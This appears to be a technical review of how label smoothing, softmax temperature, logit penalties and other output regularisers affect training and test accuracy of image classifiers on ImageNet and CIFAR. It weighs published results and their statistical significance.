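Varying the softmax temperature is a cleaner way to test whether the course of training matters. If the softmax divides the logits by a temperature T, a network can cancel the effect by making its logits T times larger. Without weight decay, networks trained at different temperatures can therefore reach the same probabilities and training accuracy. If temperature still affects test accuracy, the difference must come from the course of training.

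In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) analyse early training. A higher temperature T reduces the slope of the loss with respect to each logit and the effect of a logit change on the softmax, each by a factor of T. At a fixed learning rate, raising the temperature tenfold therefore slows early learning about a hundredfold. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the best learning rate was proportional to T, which offsets only one of the two factors.

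Temperature also affects how much the features change. Early in training, a network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. At a high temperature it leaves this phase before it has learned much, so most of its learning involves changing the features. At a low temperature it can learn a lot while its features barely change. Networks usually perform better when their features change.

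Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended strongly on temperature. The best temperature for a wide residual network was about 100 without batch normalisation and about 0.1 with it. Accuracy after 20 updates did not predict final accuracy, so the speed of early learning does not explain the differences. Most of the networks also reached similar confidence in their training labels, but their accuracy on new images differed.

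This is good evidence that the course of training matters, and counts against the idea that overconfidence causes overfitting. But Agarwala and colleagues matched the networks on certainty rather than training accuracy, so this is not a strict comparison of saturated networks. On ImageNet, a temperature of about 3.3 gave ResNet-50 a test accuracy of 77.37%. An earlier paper with the same training procedure reported 76.51% for plain training and 77.17% for label smoothing.

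*Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) examines how high temperatures affect a network's features. At the start of training, a high temperature makes the probabilities nearly equal, so the network has to enlarge its logits to lower the loss. It does this mainly by strengthening a few directions that line up from one layer to the next, which come to dominate the features. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the number of independent directions in the logits fell from 947 to 128.

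Final accuracy was sometimes comparable despite these changes, but the compressed features did worse on images from other datasets. Masarczyk and colleagues found that, in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the last layer's accuracy on such images fell short of the best layer's by 29% with ordinary training and by 54% when the logits started small, which has the same effect as a high temperature. Two networks can therefore have very different internal features but similar train-test gaps on the original dataset.

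Hasegawa and Sakai (2025), in *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification*, try to predict the best temperature without a search. Each logit is a sum over M features, so its typical size at the start of training grows with √M. They propose

T = 0.7239√M − 4.706

and add a batch normalisation layer just before the last layer. For 512 features, this gives a temperature of about 11.7. They report that the formula consistently beats the default temperature of 1. The value is far from the 0.1 that worked best for Agarwala and colleagues' network with batch normalisation, so the best temperature probably depends on where the normalisation sits and on other details of the network.

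Hasegawa and Sakai also point out that temperature changes the predicted probabilities, while label smoothing changes the target. Only label smoothing penalises the labelled logit for growing too large, so results on temperature show that the course of training can matter, but not that label smoothing changes it in a useful way.

### Very small datasets

If fast fitting left little to gain, the choice of loss should matter least on the smallest datasets, which networks fit most easily. The evidence points the other way. *Deep Learning on Small Datasets without Pre-Training using Cosine Loss* (2019) compares losses on several small datasets, with networks that start from random weights. Its cosine loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the network's output and the label, both treated as vectors. The length of the output has no effect. (Cosine softmax, by contrast, feeds cosines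 into ordinary cross-entropy.)

The cosine loss beat cross-entropy on all the small datasets. The largest relative improvements in accuracy were 30% on CUB, which has about 30 training photographs for each of 200 bird species, and 21% on NAB, another bird dataset. Label smoothing improved accuracy only on CUB and NAB, and remained far behind the cosine loss. On CUB, networks trained with the cosine loss exceeded the 57.8% accuracy of an older method that used hand-marked parts of each bird, while those trained with cross-entropy fell short of it.

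An ordinary-sized network can easily fit a few thousand photographs, so most of this improvement probably came from better decisions on new images rather than a looser fit to the training data. That agrees with Beck and colleagues' analysis of linear classifiers, where a logit penalty helped most when there were few training samples. Many solutions fit a small training set perfectly, and the loss has more influence over which one the network reaches.

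Fitting a small dataset easily does not seem harmful in itself, either. When Bornschein and colleagues trained on about 2.3 ImageNet images per class, a ResNet-101 with four times the usual number of channels did no worse than the standard one.

### Whether the loss still selects a better network

The main objection to this view is that networks with the same training accuracy can perform differently on new images, so the choice of loss may still lead training to a better network. The cropping, temperature and small-dataset results all show such differences, but they don't establish how much difference label smoothing makes in ordinary CIFAR-10 training.

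Zhou, You and colleagues tested this most directly. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with plain cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss and squared error, using standard augmentation and averaging three runs for each setting. In the widest network, training accuracy reached 100% with all four losses. The largest difference in test accuracy between any two losses was 1.04 points in a network a quarter of the standard width after 100 epochs, and 0.36 points in one twice the standard width after 800 epochs. They conclude that some losses appear better mainly because training usually stops before the network reaches its best solution.

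A difference of 0.36 points on a test set of 10,000 images may be noise or a real effect. If test accuracy were 95%, it would be about 7% of the remaining errors. Guo and colleagues' smoothed network still had a lower test error than the plain one after 800 epochs, but their network was narrower and they used no augmentation, which may have left more room for smoothing to help.

The two results are compatible if the benefit of smoothing depends on what else limits overfitting. The choice of loss can still matter despite saturation, but label smoothing is unlikely to narrow the CIFAR-10 gap by more than a few tenths of a point for a wide network trained with augmentation on a long schedule.

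## Training and test accuracy on ImageNet

On ImageNet, a standard network usually still misclassifies several per cent of its training images when training ends. An output regulariser can therefore narrow the accuracy gap by raising test accuracy or by lowering training accuracy, which makes ImageNet a better test of the three views than CIFAR-10. In the most careful comparison, label smoothing narrowed a gap of 16.6 points by 0.6 points, entirely by raising test accuracy. The other methods narrowed it by 1.3 to 2.7 points, but on average more than half of that came from lower training accuracy.

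### Nine losses on the same network

The figures come from Kornblith, Lee and colleagues' 2020 study *What's in a Loss Function for Image Classification?*, later retitled *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each of nine losses. They chose each regulariser's strength and stopping epoch on held-out training images, running each setting three times. For label smoothing, they searched weights from 0.08 to 0.12. They then retrained on the full training set and tested on the official validation images, which they had not used for tuning.

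All nine losses shared the same augmentation, weight decay and learning rate schedule. The plain network is therefore already regularised, and the table shows what each output method adds to that regularisation. The last two columns split the narrowing of the train-test gap into the change in training accuracy and the change in test accuracy.

| Loss | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Fall in training accuracy | Rise in test accuracy |
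|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax cross-entropy | 93.61 | 77.0 | 16.6 | – | – |
| Label smoothing | 93.62 | 77.6 | 16.0 | −0.01 | 0.6 |
| Logit penalty | 93.04 | 77.7 | 15.3 | 0.57 | 0.7 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 93.22 | 77.9 | 15.3 | 0.39 | 0.9 |
| Logit normalisation | 92.86 | 77.8 | 15.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Dropout on the penultimate layer | 92.25 | 77.5 | 14.8 | 1.36 | 0.5 |
| Cosine softmax | 92.47 | 77.9 | 14.6 | 1.14 | 0.9 |
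| Squared error | 91.65 | 77.2 | 14.5 | 1.96 | 0.2 |
| Extra L2 on the final layer | 91.62 | 77.7 | 13.9 | 1.99 | 0.7 |

The standard errors over eight runs are at most 0.04 points for training accuracy and 0.06 for test accuracy. Chance variation between runs therefore cannot explain label smoothing's gain of 0.6 points.

These changes are small compared with those other regularisers can produce. In the Inception v3 runs of Zhang and colleagues, augmentation, dropout and weight decay together narrowed the train-test gap by about 25 percentage points.

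### What each method gives up

Networks trained with label smoothing classified about 300 more of the 50,000 test images correctly than networks trained without it. Training accuracy was the same for both, to within measurement error.

Extra L2 has the narrowest gap, but three quarters of the reduction comes from misclassifying about 25,000 more training images. Ranking the methods by gap alone would put it well ahead of label smoothing, although its test accuracy is only 0.1 points higher.

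Squared error is the clearest case of a narrower gap with almost no gain in test accuracy. Its gap is 2.2 points smaller than that of plain cross-entropy, but about nine tenths of the difference comes from lower training accuracy. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this, since Kornblith and colleagues found settings that worked better than those recommended in an earlier paper on squared error.

Squared error looks worse still on top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the labelled class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Compared with the plain networks, it lowered top-5 accuracy from 99.33% to 98.59% on the training images and from 93.40% to 92.79% on the test images. The gap narrowed slightly, from 5.9 to 5.8 points, because training accuracy fell more than test accuracy. Label smoothing slightly raised both, to 99.43% on the training images and 93.78% on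 the test images.

Kornblith and colleagues say the training accuracies are consistent with the idea that regularisation sacrifices training accuracy to gain test accuracy, with label smoothing as an exception. The other seven methods did lower training accuracy and raise test accuracy, but larger falls don't seem to have brought larger gains. Extra L2 and squared error lowered training accuracy by the same amount, but extra L2 gained 0.7 points on the test set and squared error gained 0.2. Sigmoid cross-entropy lowered training accuracy by a third as much as cosine softmax and had the same test gain. The correlation between the fall in training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy is about −0.5 across the eight alternatives, and about −0.1 without squared error. With so few methods neither correlation means much, but there is no sign that fitting the training set less closely causes the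 improvement.

This counts somewhat against the view that output regularisers work by limiting how closely the model fits the training data. It is more consistent with the view that they lead training to a different solution.

### How reliable the training accuracies are

For testing, Kornblith and colleagues resized each image to 256 pixels on its shorter side and cropped the central 224 by 224 pixels. They trained the network on random crops covering between 10% and 100% of the image, half of them mirrored. The paper does not specify which kind of crop they used to measure training accuracy.

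The training figures probably came from central crops, which would make them directly comparable with the test figures. A random crop that covers a tenth of a photograph will often miss most of the object, so 93.6% would be a remarkably high training accuracy on random crops. If the figures did come from random crops, the true gap is wider than 16.6 points.

The choice matters less when comparing losses. All nine sets of networks were presumably measured the same way, so harder crops would lower every training accuracy, though not necessarily by the same amount. If dropout stayed on during scoring, that would also explain some of its 1.36-point fall.

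Kornblith and colleagues measured test accuracy with a moving average of the weights, not the weights from the last training step. Each update keeps 99.99% of the previous average, so the average covers roughly the last 10,000 updates, or about 32 epochs at 313 updates per epoch with batches of 4,096 images. Averaging smooths out the noise of individual updates. Networks evaluated at their final weights might have somewhat different train-test gaps, and the difference may not be the same for every loss.

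### Stopping at different epochs

Training with each loss stopped at the epoch with the highest holdout accuracy, which is a more serious complication. It stopped at epoch 146 for plain cross-entropy, 152 for logit normalisation, 158 for cosine softmax, 166 for sigmoid cross-entropy, 168 for extra L2, 172 for dropout, 180 for both label smoothing and the logit penalty, and 196 for squared error.

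This fairly tests how accurate each method can get, but because the regularised networks had more time to fit, it is a poor test of whether a method slows fitting.

The seven methods with lower training accuracy than the plain network trained for 6 to 50 epochs longer, so too little training cannot explain the difference.

For label smoothing, the tie at 93.6% is harder to interpret because the smoothed networks took 34 more epochs to reach it. The learning rate shrank by 2.5% per epoch, so it fell by a further 58% over those 34 epochs, and networks usually fit their training images more closely as the learning rate falls. The smoothed networks therefore probably had lower training accuracy than the plain ones at epoch 146. That would be expected under the restraint view, but it differs from the CIFAR-10 runs of Guo and colleagues, in which smoothing made training error fall faster.

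How much of the narrowing comes from training accuracy and how much from test accuracy therefore depends on the stopping rule. Suppose the plain network had also continued to epoch 180 and reached, to use invented numbers, 94.5% training accuracy and 76.9% test accuracy, a gap of 17.6 points. Label smoothing would then have narrowed the gap by 1.6 points instead of 0.6, and more than half of the narrowing would have come from lower training accuracy. The claim that smoothing narrows the gap only by raising test accuracy is true of networks stopped at their best epochs, but may well be false of networks stopped at the same epoch.

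All eight alternative losses reached their best epoch later than plain cross-entropy, which is weak evidence that output regularisers delay overfitting. Kornblith and colleagues note that stopping early was important for the best accuracy with their learning rate schedule, so longer training eventually reduced accuracy. The evidence is weak because plain cross-entropy would come first one time in nine even if the losses had no effect on the best epoch, and because accuracy changes slowly near its peak, which makes the exact epoch uncertain.

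### Comparing networks at the same training accuracy

Stopping a network's training earlier tends to lower its training accuracy and narrow its train-test gap. An output regulariser might narrow the gap only because it also leaves the network less fully trained.

Kornblith and colleagues tested this by plotting validation accuracy against training accuracy throughout training. At the same training accuracy, the regularised networks had higher validation accuracy than the plain ones. Neither axis shows the number of epochs, so different stopping points do not affect the comparison.

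Judging roughly from the nine-loss table, stopping the plain network early could have matched extra L2's training accuracy but probably not its test accuracy. The plain network must have passed through extra L2's training accuracy, about 91.6%, on its way to 93.6%. Its holdout accuracy at that earlier point was no higher than at epoch 146, its best epoch, so its test accuracy was probably no higher than about 77.0%, compared with 77.7% for extra L2.

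Longer training does not explain the gains either. Some alternatives, such as logit normalisation, appear to have had higher validation accuracy than plain cross-entropy throughout training. Kornblith and colleagues also slowed the learning rate decay for networks trained with AutoAugment, which then needed about twice as many epochs. Sigmoid cross-entropy's lead over plain cross-entropy grew from 0.8 to 1.0 points.

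The plot shows that the regularised networks reached better solutions than the plain networks at the same level of fit to the training set. It does not show how quickly they reached them, so determining whether label smoothing also slows fitting would require training accuracies for smoothed and plain networks at the same epoch.

### How much of the gap is overfitting

Some of the 16.6-point gap probably reflects the different source of the validation images, Flickr, rather than overfitting. The holdout set avoids that difference.

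Plain cross-entropy scored 79.9% on the holdout set and 77.0% on the official validation set, a difference that Kornblith and colleagues attribute mainly to the images. If they are right, overfitting accounts for about 93.6 − 79.9 = 13.7 points of the train-test gap. The remaining 2.9 points, about a sixth of the gap, come from the validation images being different or harder.

The two test figures are not strictly comparable:

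- The holdout figure is the highest accuracy each network reached at any point in training, averaged over three runs. Picking the peak on the same images inflates it slightly. The official figure is the average of eight runs stopped at an epoch chosen in advance.
- The networks behind the holdout figure trained on about 4% fewer images, which should lower it slightly.
- Near-copies may raise the holdout figure. According to Recht and colleagues, ImageNet's makers seem to have searched for duplicates only by comparing raw pixels, a method that can miss shifted or recoloured versions of a picture. If such copies remain in the training collection, some holdout images will have close relatives among the images the network trained on.

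The first two effects are probably small and partly cancel each other out. The third is harder to estimate, and it would mean that overfitting accounts for more than 13.7 points.

The choice of test images can have a much larger effect, as a third test set shows. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images from Flickr, mostly from the year after the original collection ended. They gathered 208,145 candidates and asked at least ten paid workers whether each one showed the intended class. They included original validation images in the same tasks to measure how often workers accepted them. For each class, they then sampled ten new images with a similar spread of acceptance rates, and checked the whole set by hand to remove mistakes. On average, workers accepted the new images 73% of the time and the original ones 71% of the time.

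Even with this matching, the plain ResNet-50 networks of Kornblith and colleagues scored only 65.0% on the new set. The table compares results on the three test sets for the losses tested on all three. For methods with an adjustable strength, the holdout column gives accuracy at the best setting.

| Loss | Holdout set (%) | Official validation set (%) | New test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax cross-entropy | 79.9 | 77.0 | 65.0 |
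| Dropout on the penultimate layer | 80.3 | 77.5 | 65.4 |
| Label smoothing | 80.4 | 77.6 | 65.7 |
| Logit penalty | 80.5 | 77.7 | 65.8 |
| Logit normalisation | 80.4 | 77.8 | 65.8 |
| Cosine softmax | 80.6 | 77.9 | 65.8 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 80.6 | 77.9 | 65.9 |

With plain cross-entropy, the train-test gap is about 14, 17 or 29 points, depending on which of three test sets is used. The benefit of an output regulariser is nearly the same on all three. Label smoothing gains 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 points respectively, and the average gain over all six methods is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7.

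I find this the most reassuring result for label smoothing on ImageNet. The gain persists on the holdout set, where it would nearly vanish if it came only from handling the Flickr images better. Most of it is a real improvement on new images from the training collection, which is what people usually mean by less overfitting. The improvement is still small, since smoothing removes only about half a point of a holdout gap of nearly 14 points.

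### Test loss can move the other way

The same networks show why the loss gap is a poor substitute for the accuracy gap. The logit penalty raised test accuracy by 0.7 points, but it also raised test loss from 0.981 to 1.041, the highest among the eight loss functions compared. Label smoothing lowered test loss to 0.947. The comparison excluded squared error, which does not produce probabilities.

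Kornblith and colleagues then used the holdout images to fit one temperature for each network. This lowered the test loss to 0.917 for the plain network and 0.941 for the smoothed one. Label smoothing had given the lower test loss before this adjustment, but gave the higher one after it. Its 0.6-point advantage in accuracy did not change.

The smoothed network's lower test loss therefore came largely from having more suitable confidence to begin with.

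### Early results and other networks

Label smoothing's gain on ImageNet was small from the start. Szegedy and colleagues improved their Inception-v2 network by adding changes one at a time and keeping each one.

| Change | Test error afterwards (%) | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 23.4 | – |
| A different training algorithm, RMSProp | 23.1 | 0.3 |
| Label smoothing | 22.8 | 0.3 |
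| Smaller filters in place of the large ones in the first layer | 21.6 | 1.2 |
| Batch normalisation in an auxiliary classifier | 21.2 | 0.4 |

Label smoothing also cut the top-5 error from 6.3% to 6.1%. Szegedy and colleagues report a consistent improvement of about 0.2 percentage points in both top-1 and top-5 error. These are all test errors, so they don't show whether training accuracy also changed.

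"Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision" reports results on 48,238 of the 50,000 validation images, omitting those on an exclusion list. Including them raised the test error by about 0.2 percentage points. The omission doesn't affect comparisons between the paper's own networks, but the difference is nearly as large as the effect of smoothing, so comparing the paper's figures with those from another paper could easily mislead.

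Measuring a difference this small takes several training runs. In the ResNet-50 experiments, even the two most similar networks disagreed on 13.9% of the validation images, or almost 7,000. Label smoothing's gain of 300 images is the net result of thousands of changes in both directions. Based on the standard errors, the difference between one run with label smoothing and one without would vary by about 0.2 points by chance. If Inception-v2 is similar, a single comparison could show a gain of 0.3 points when the true effect was anywhere from zero to about 0.7.

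In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Inception-v4 networks scored 80.9% both with and without label smoothing. The paper reports a margin of error for its CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 accuracies but not for these two, and the smoothing weight was not tuned extensively. The result is compatible with no effect or with a gain of a few tenths of a point.

Over three runs per loss on Inception v3, Kornblith and colleagues measured 78.6% accuracy with plain cross-entropy, 78.8% with label smoothing and 79.1% with sigmoid cross-entropy, the best of the losses. They reused their ResNet-50 settings and retuned only the stopping epoch, so better tuning might have increased the gains. Still, label smoothing has added 0.3, 0.2 and 0.0 points across three generations of Inception networks, so ResNet-50's gain of 0.6 looks high. Label smoothing probably helps some network designs more than others.

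Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem of different stopping points in their 2025 MaxSup experiments by training every ResNet for 200 epochs, whichever loss it used. They also kept the other training settings the same. Label smoothing raised ResNet-50's test accuracy by 0.5 points, close to the 0.6-point gain found when training with each loss was stopped at its best epoch. The agreement is encouraging, though some of the plain networks in these newer experiments scored suspiciously low. The main MaxSup comparison covers only test accuracy, so it confirms the size of the gain but doesn't show how label smoothing affected the fit on the training images.

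## Test accuracy on CIFAR-10

Output regularisers probably raise test accuracy on CIFAR-10, but usually by less than one percentage point, and some published gains are too small to distinguish from chance. Networks usually fit nearly all the training images, so any change in the accuracy gap has to come almost entirely from test accuracy. Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) obtained one of the firmest results in *Deconstructing the Regularization of BatchNorm* by testing the logit penalty over ten runs, but their network lacked batch normalisation, which most image classifiers have.

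| Network | Regulariser | Test accuracy without it (%) | Test accuracy with it (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-layer DenseNet | Label smoothing | 92.96 | 93.11 | +0.15 |
| 40-layer DenseNet | Confidence penalty | 92.96 | 93.23 | +0.27 |
| AlexNet, more accurate version | Label smoothing | 86.8 | 86.7 | −0.1 |
| AlexNet, less accurate version | Label smoothing | 79.98 | 80.66 | +0.68 |
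| AlexNet, less accurate version | Label Smoothing++ | 79.98 | 81.19 | +1.21 |
| Wide ResNet without batch normalisation | Logit penalty | 94.9 | 95.5 | +0.6 |

Wei and colleagues' 1.6-point gain from label smoothing on clean labels is larger than any of these, but some other difference between their runs may have caused part of it.

### A DenseNet without augmentation

Pereyra and colleagues used a DenseNet with 40 layers and about a million weights. Each layer in a DenseNet receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in its block. They trained the network for 300 epochs without augmentation, in batches of 50 images, and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 150 and 225.

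They chose the strength of each regulariser using 5,000 held-out training images and then retrained on all 50,000. A smoothing weight of 0.1 did best out of six values from 0.05 to 0.5. For the confidence penalty, the best value of β was also 0.1, the smallest of the five they tried, so a weaker penalty might have done better.

A DenseNet's test error was 7.04% with dropout alone, 6.89% with dropout and label smoothing, and 6.77% with dropout and the confidence penalty. Every network used dropout, so the results don't show what either method would do without it.

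These gains are small next to those from other changes. In the earlier results that Pereyra and colleagues list for comparison, a 100-layer DenseNet had a test error of 5.77%, against 7.00% for the 40-layer version, and dropout cut the error of a fractal network from 10.18% to 7.33%.

With augmentation, Pereyra and colleagues found no gain from the confidence penalty or from other regularisers, including dropout. They give no figures for these runs and do not name label smoothing among the regularisers tested. They say in their abstract that label smoothing and the confidence penalty improve state-of-the-art models across six benchmarks, but their evidence for CIFAR-10 is gains of 0.15 and 0.27 points in a small network trained without augmentation.

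They also give no training accuracy for CIFAR-10, so the change in the gap has to be inferred. If all three networks reached 100% on the training images, the gap narrowed from 7.04 points to 6.89 and 6.77.

### How large a difference chance can produce

Label smoothing corrected a net 15 of the 10,000 test images, and the confidence penalty a net 27. For an error rate e measured on n images, the standard error is

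√(e(1 − e)/n)

For an error rate of 7.04% on 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.26 points, or 26 images. If each network had been tested on its own random sample of that size, the standard error of the difference between two networks would be about 0.36 points, which is larger than either gain.

This calculation is too pessimistic, however, because the networks faced the same images. Some pictures are hard for every network and others are easy for every network, and neither kind affects the comparison. Only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If the plain network alone is right on b images and the regularised network alone is right on c, then

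difference = (c − b)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n

Suppose the plain network correctly classifies 187 images that the regularised network gets wrong, and the regularised network correctly classifies 214 that the plain network gets wrong. The difference of 27 images has a standard error of about 20, so chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 18% of the time. A net gain of 15 images would be less than one standard error.

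The total of 401 images in this example is invented, but probably about right. In Kornblith and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the two most similar networks disagreed on 13.9% of images at an error rate of about 23%. The same ratio of disagreements to errors would give roughly 400 images here. The gain of 27 would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the total were below about 190, which seems low for two networks that each make about 700 mistakes. Pereyra and colleagues could have settled this by counting the images on which their networks differed.

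Even a count on the same images compares only two trained networks. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so a second run of the same method gives a slightly different accuracy. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a difference of 0.27 points reaches two standard errors with about five runs per method, and a difference of 0.15 with about fifteen. Pereyra and colleagues report a margin of 0.06 points for their MNIST results, but for CIFAR-10 they report neither a margin nor the number of runs.

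With 5,000 held-out images for tuning, the standard error of one error rate is about 0.36 points, so the chosen smoothing weight may have scored best by chance. This doesn't bias the test scores, because the test images played no part in the choice.

### Two versions of AlexNet

The two AlexNet results appear to conflict. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, test accuracy was 86.8% (±0.2) without smoothing and 86.7% (±0.3) with it. In *Label Smoothing++*, test accuracy rose from 79.98% (±0.17) to 80.66% (±0.20) with smoothing.

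The gain of 0.68 points in the second experiment is about 2.6 times its combined margin, so it is unlikely to be chance. The fall of 0.1 points in the first is well within its combined margin of 0.36, so that result is compatible with a moderate gain or a moderate loss. The two results differ by less than twice the combined margin of all four figures.

Without smoothing, the two networks differ by almost seven points in test accuracy, so the papers must have used different versions of AlexNet or trained it quite differently. Smoothing may have helped the less accurate network because it had more mistakes to correct, but two experiments are too few to establish that.

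*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* also varied the smoothing weight on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of a ResNet-56 rose with weights up to 0.6, while AlexNet's fell slightly. A weight of 0.6 lowers the target for the labelled class to 46%, which is far more smoothing than people normally use. This difference between the networks suggests that network design matters as much as the regulariser.

### Learning how to share out the smoothing

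For a picture of a dog, ordinary label smoothing gives "truck" the same target as "cat". *Label Smoothing++* introduces a method that keeps the labelled class at 90% and learns how to divide the other 10% among the wrong classes. All images of a class share the same division, which starts out equal and changes during training.

Ordinary cross-entropy cannot learn this division well. For a given set of predictions it is lowest when the whole 10% goes to whichever wrong class the network already rates highest, so the targets would collapse onto one class. The method therefore uses two losses, where q is the target and p the network's prediction:

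- H(q, p) updates only the network.
- H(p, q) updates only the division of the 10%.

The second loss is lowest when the division matches the network's average split of probability among the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, the learned target for dogs gave extra weight to cats.

This raised AlexNet's accuracy to 81.19%, 0.53 points above ordinary smoothing and again about 2.6 times the combined margin. Learning the division with ordinary cross-entropy gave 80.45%, slightly worse than ordinary smoothing. Letting both losses update both the network and the division gave 79.92%, about the same as no smoothing.

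Online label smoothing, which mixes the hard label with the network's average predictions for each class, scored 80.71%, too close to ordinary smoothing's 80.66% to count as an improvement. Only one other method, tested on one fairly weak network, therefore provides evidence that there is a better way to distribute the smoothing. Accuracy improved when that method gave the wrong classes unequal targets, which still suggests that the benefit of smoothing doesn't come from keeping those targets equal.

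### The logit penalty and batch normalisation

To find out why batch normalisation improves accuracy, Dauphin and Cubuk replaced it with simple penalties in a 28-layer wide residual network. To keep training stable, they initialised the weights so that the outputs would not explode. They trained for 200 epochs with flipped and shifted images, tuned each penalty on 5,000 held-out images, and reported the median of ten runs.

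| Change to the network without batch normalisation | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy on distorted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 82.8 |
| Penalty that standardises every intermediate layer | 95.0 | 83.4 |
| Logit penalty | 95.5 | 84.1 |
| Penalty on the size of the final features | 95.5 | 84.1 |
| Batch normalisation | 96.1 | 82.8 |

The logit penalty raised test accuracy by 0.6 points, nearly three times the combined margin, and removed about 12% of the network's errors. This gain came with data augmentation, whereas Pereyra and colleagues saw no benefit from the confidence penalty under augmentation. The gain was larger on distorted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, at 1.3 points.

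Dauphin and Cubuk use a strong penalty. They divide the squared length of the logit vector by the number of classes and set the coefficient to 1.0, which for ten classes equals a β of 0.1 in the formula CE(z) + β‖z‖². If the wrong classes have equal logits, the loss is lowest when the labelled class's logit is about 2.4 higher, which gives that class a probability of only 56%, compared with a target of 91% under the usual amount of label smoothing.

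The result may not carry over to ordinary networks, which use batch normalisation. Batch normalisation alone improved accuracy by twice as much as the penalty, and Dauphin and Cubuk did not report CIFAR-10 results with both. They found that without batch normalisation, the final features and the logits grew much larger during training. A logit penalty may therefore have some of the same effect as batch normalisation, and would then help less in a network that already has it.

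They also argue that the size of the features matters more than the size of the logits. In their ImageNet experiments, networks with a logit penalty were as accurate as those with batch normalisation when their features were about the same size, but much less accurate when only their logits were similar in size. This is a problem for the argument from overconfidence, because it suggests that limiting the logits helps mainly through its effect on the features.

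The tables don't include training accuracy. If the networks reached 100% training accuracy both with and without the penalty, the train-test gap narrowed from 5.1 to 4.5 percentage points.

### Larger networks and longer training

Zhou and colleagues (2022) compared four losses. The largest difference in test accuracy between any two of them fell from 1.04 points in the narrowest network after 100 epochs to 0.36 points in the widest after 800. The smaller difference is about what chance would produce. If the losses were equally good and single runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest and lowest of four three-run means would differ by about 0.24 points on average, and by 0.36 or more about one time in eight. A difference of 1.04 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance unless narrow networks vary much more from run to run.

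Zhou and colleagues used a held-out tenth of the training images, rather than the test images, to choose which epoch's network to test. But they used the same weight decay for all four losses on CIFAR-10, which may have suited some losses better than others.

They attribute the shrinking difference to neural collapse, which the narrow network was still far from reaching. After 100 epochs, its spread within classes, relative to the distance between classes, was about a thousand times as large as the wide network's after 800.

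Guo and colleagues draw a different conclusion from similar measurements. Their smoothed ResNet-18 had a lower test error than the plain one, and its classes were tighter and more evenly spaced. At equal tightness, the smoothed network's classes were still more evenly spaced. They suggest that even spacing helps a network classify new images and that too much tightness is a sign of overfitting.

The second half of that suggestion fits their own results poorly, because the network trained with label smoothing had both tighter classes and lower test error. The experiment also changes tightness and spacing together, so it cannot show which of them, if either, improves accuracy. A network trained to have evenly spaced but loose classes would be a better test.

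Guo and colleagues varied the smoothing weight from zero to nearly one. Test error was high at the extremes but changed little between 0.02 and 0.8. Over that range, the target for the labelled class falls from about 98% to 28%. If smoothing worked by restraining confidence, such a large change should have visibly affected accuracy. Beck and colleagues found the same insensitivity in linear classifiers.

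Smoothing had a clearer effect on how well the network's confidence matched its accuracy. The average mismatch was 5.13 percentage points for the plain network and 3.78 for the smoothed one. Guo and colleagues then tuned a temperature for each network after training, which cut the mismatch to 1.41 points for the plain network and 1.89 for the smoothed one. The plain network had the smaller mismatch after tuning, though its accuracy did not change.

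### More classes and fewer images per class

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only 500 per class instead of 5,000. Test errors are typically above 20%, so a network that reaches 100% training accuracy has a train-test gap of more than 20 points, which a regulariser could narrow by much more than it could on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Plain training (%) | Label smoothing (%) | Change (points) |
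|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.87 | 77.26 | +1.39 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.38 | 79.06 | −0.32 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.79 | 78.80 | +0.01 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.66 | 79.88 | +0.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.04 | 80.38 | +1.34 |

The average gain in these CIFAR-100 results from *Label Smoothing++* is about 0.5 points, or 2.5% of the remaining errors, compared with 0.15 points, or 2.1%, for DenseNet on CIFAR-10. The train-test gap and the gain from smoothing seem to grow by roughly the same factor on harder data with fewer images per class, so smoothing still removes only a small share of the gap.

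That average is rough because *Label Smoothing++* appears to take the plain and smoothed figures from earlier papers, which may have trained their networks differently. The plain ResNet-34 beats the deeper ResNet-50, which would be surprising if both were trained the same way.

Zhou and colleagues also found slightly larger differences between losses on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even in their widest network after 800 epochs. Training accuracy had reached 100% with every loss, but some networks were still moving towards collapse. They guess that larger networks or longer training would remove the remaining differences, but did not test this.

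### Whether the gap ever widens

None of these studies clearly shows an output regulariser widening the gap on CIFAR-10. The gap would widen if test accuracy fell while training accuracy stayed near 100%, or if training accuracy rose by more than test accuracy.

The closest case to a fall in test accuracy is AlexNet in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, which lost a tenth of a point at a smoothing weight of 0.1. This is too small to distinguish from no change. The paper describes training accuracy as "nearly perfect" in the experiments that varied the smoothing weight, though this may refer only to the ResNet-56. If it also applies to AlexNet, any loss of test accuracy widened the train-test gap by about the same amount.

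Zhou and colleagues report a much larger fall on miniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In a narrow network trained for 100 epochs, label smoothing lowered test accuracy from 71.95% with plain cross-entropy to 70.40%. In a wide network trained for 800 epochs, it raised test accuracy from 79.30% to 80.20%. They do not give training accuracies for these runs. A narrow network may stop well short of 100% training accuracy, so smoothing could have lowered training accuracy by more than the 1.55-point fall in test accuracy, and the gap could have narrowed or widened.

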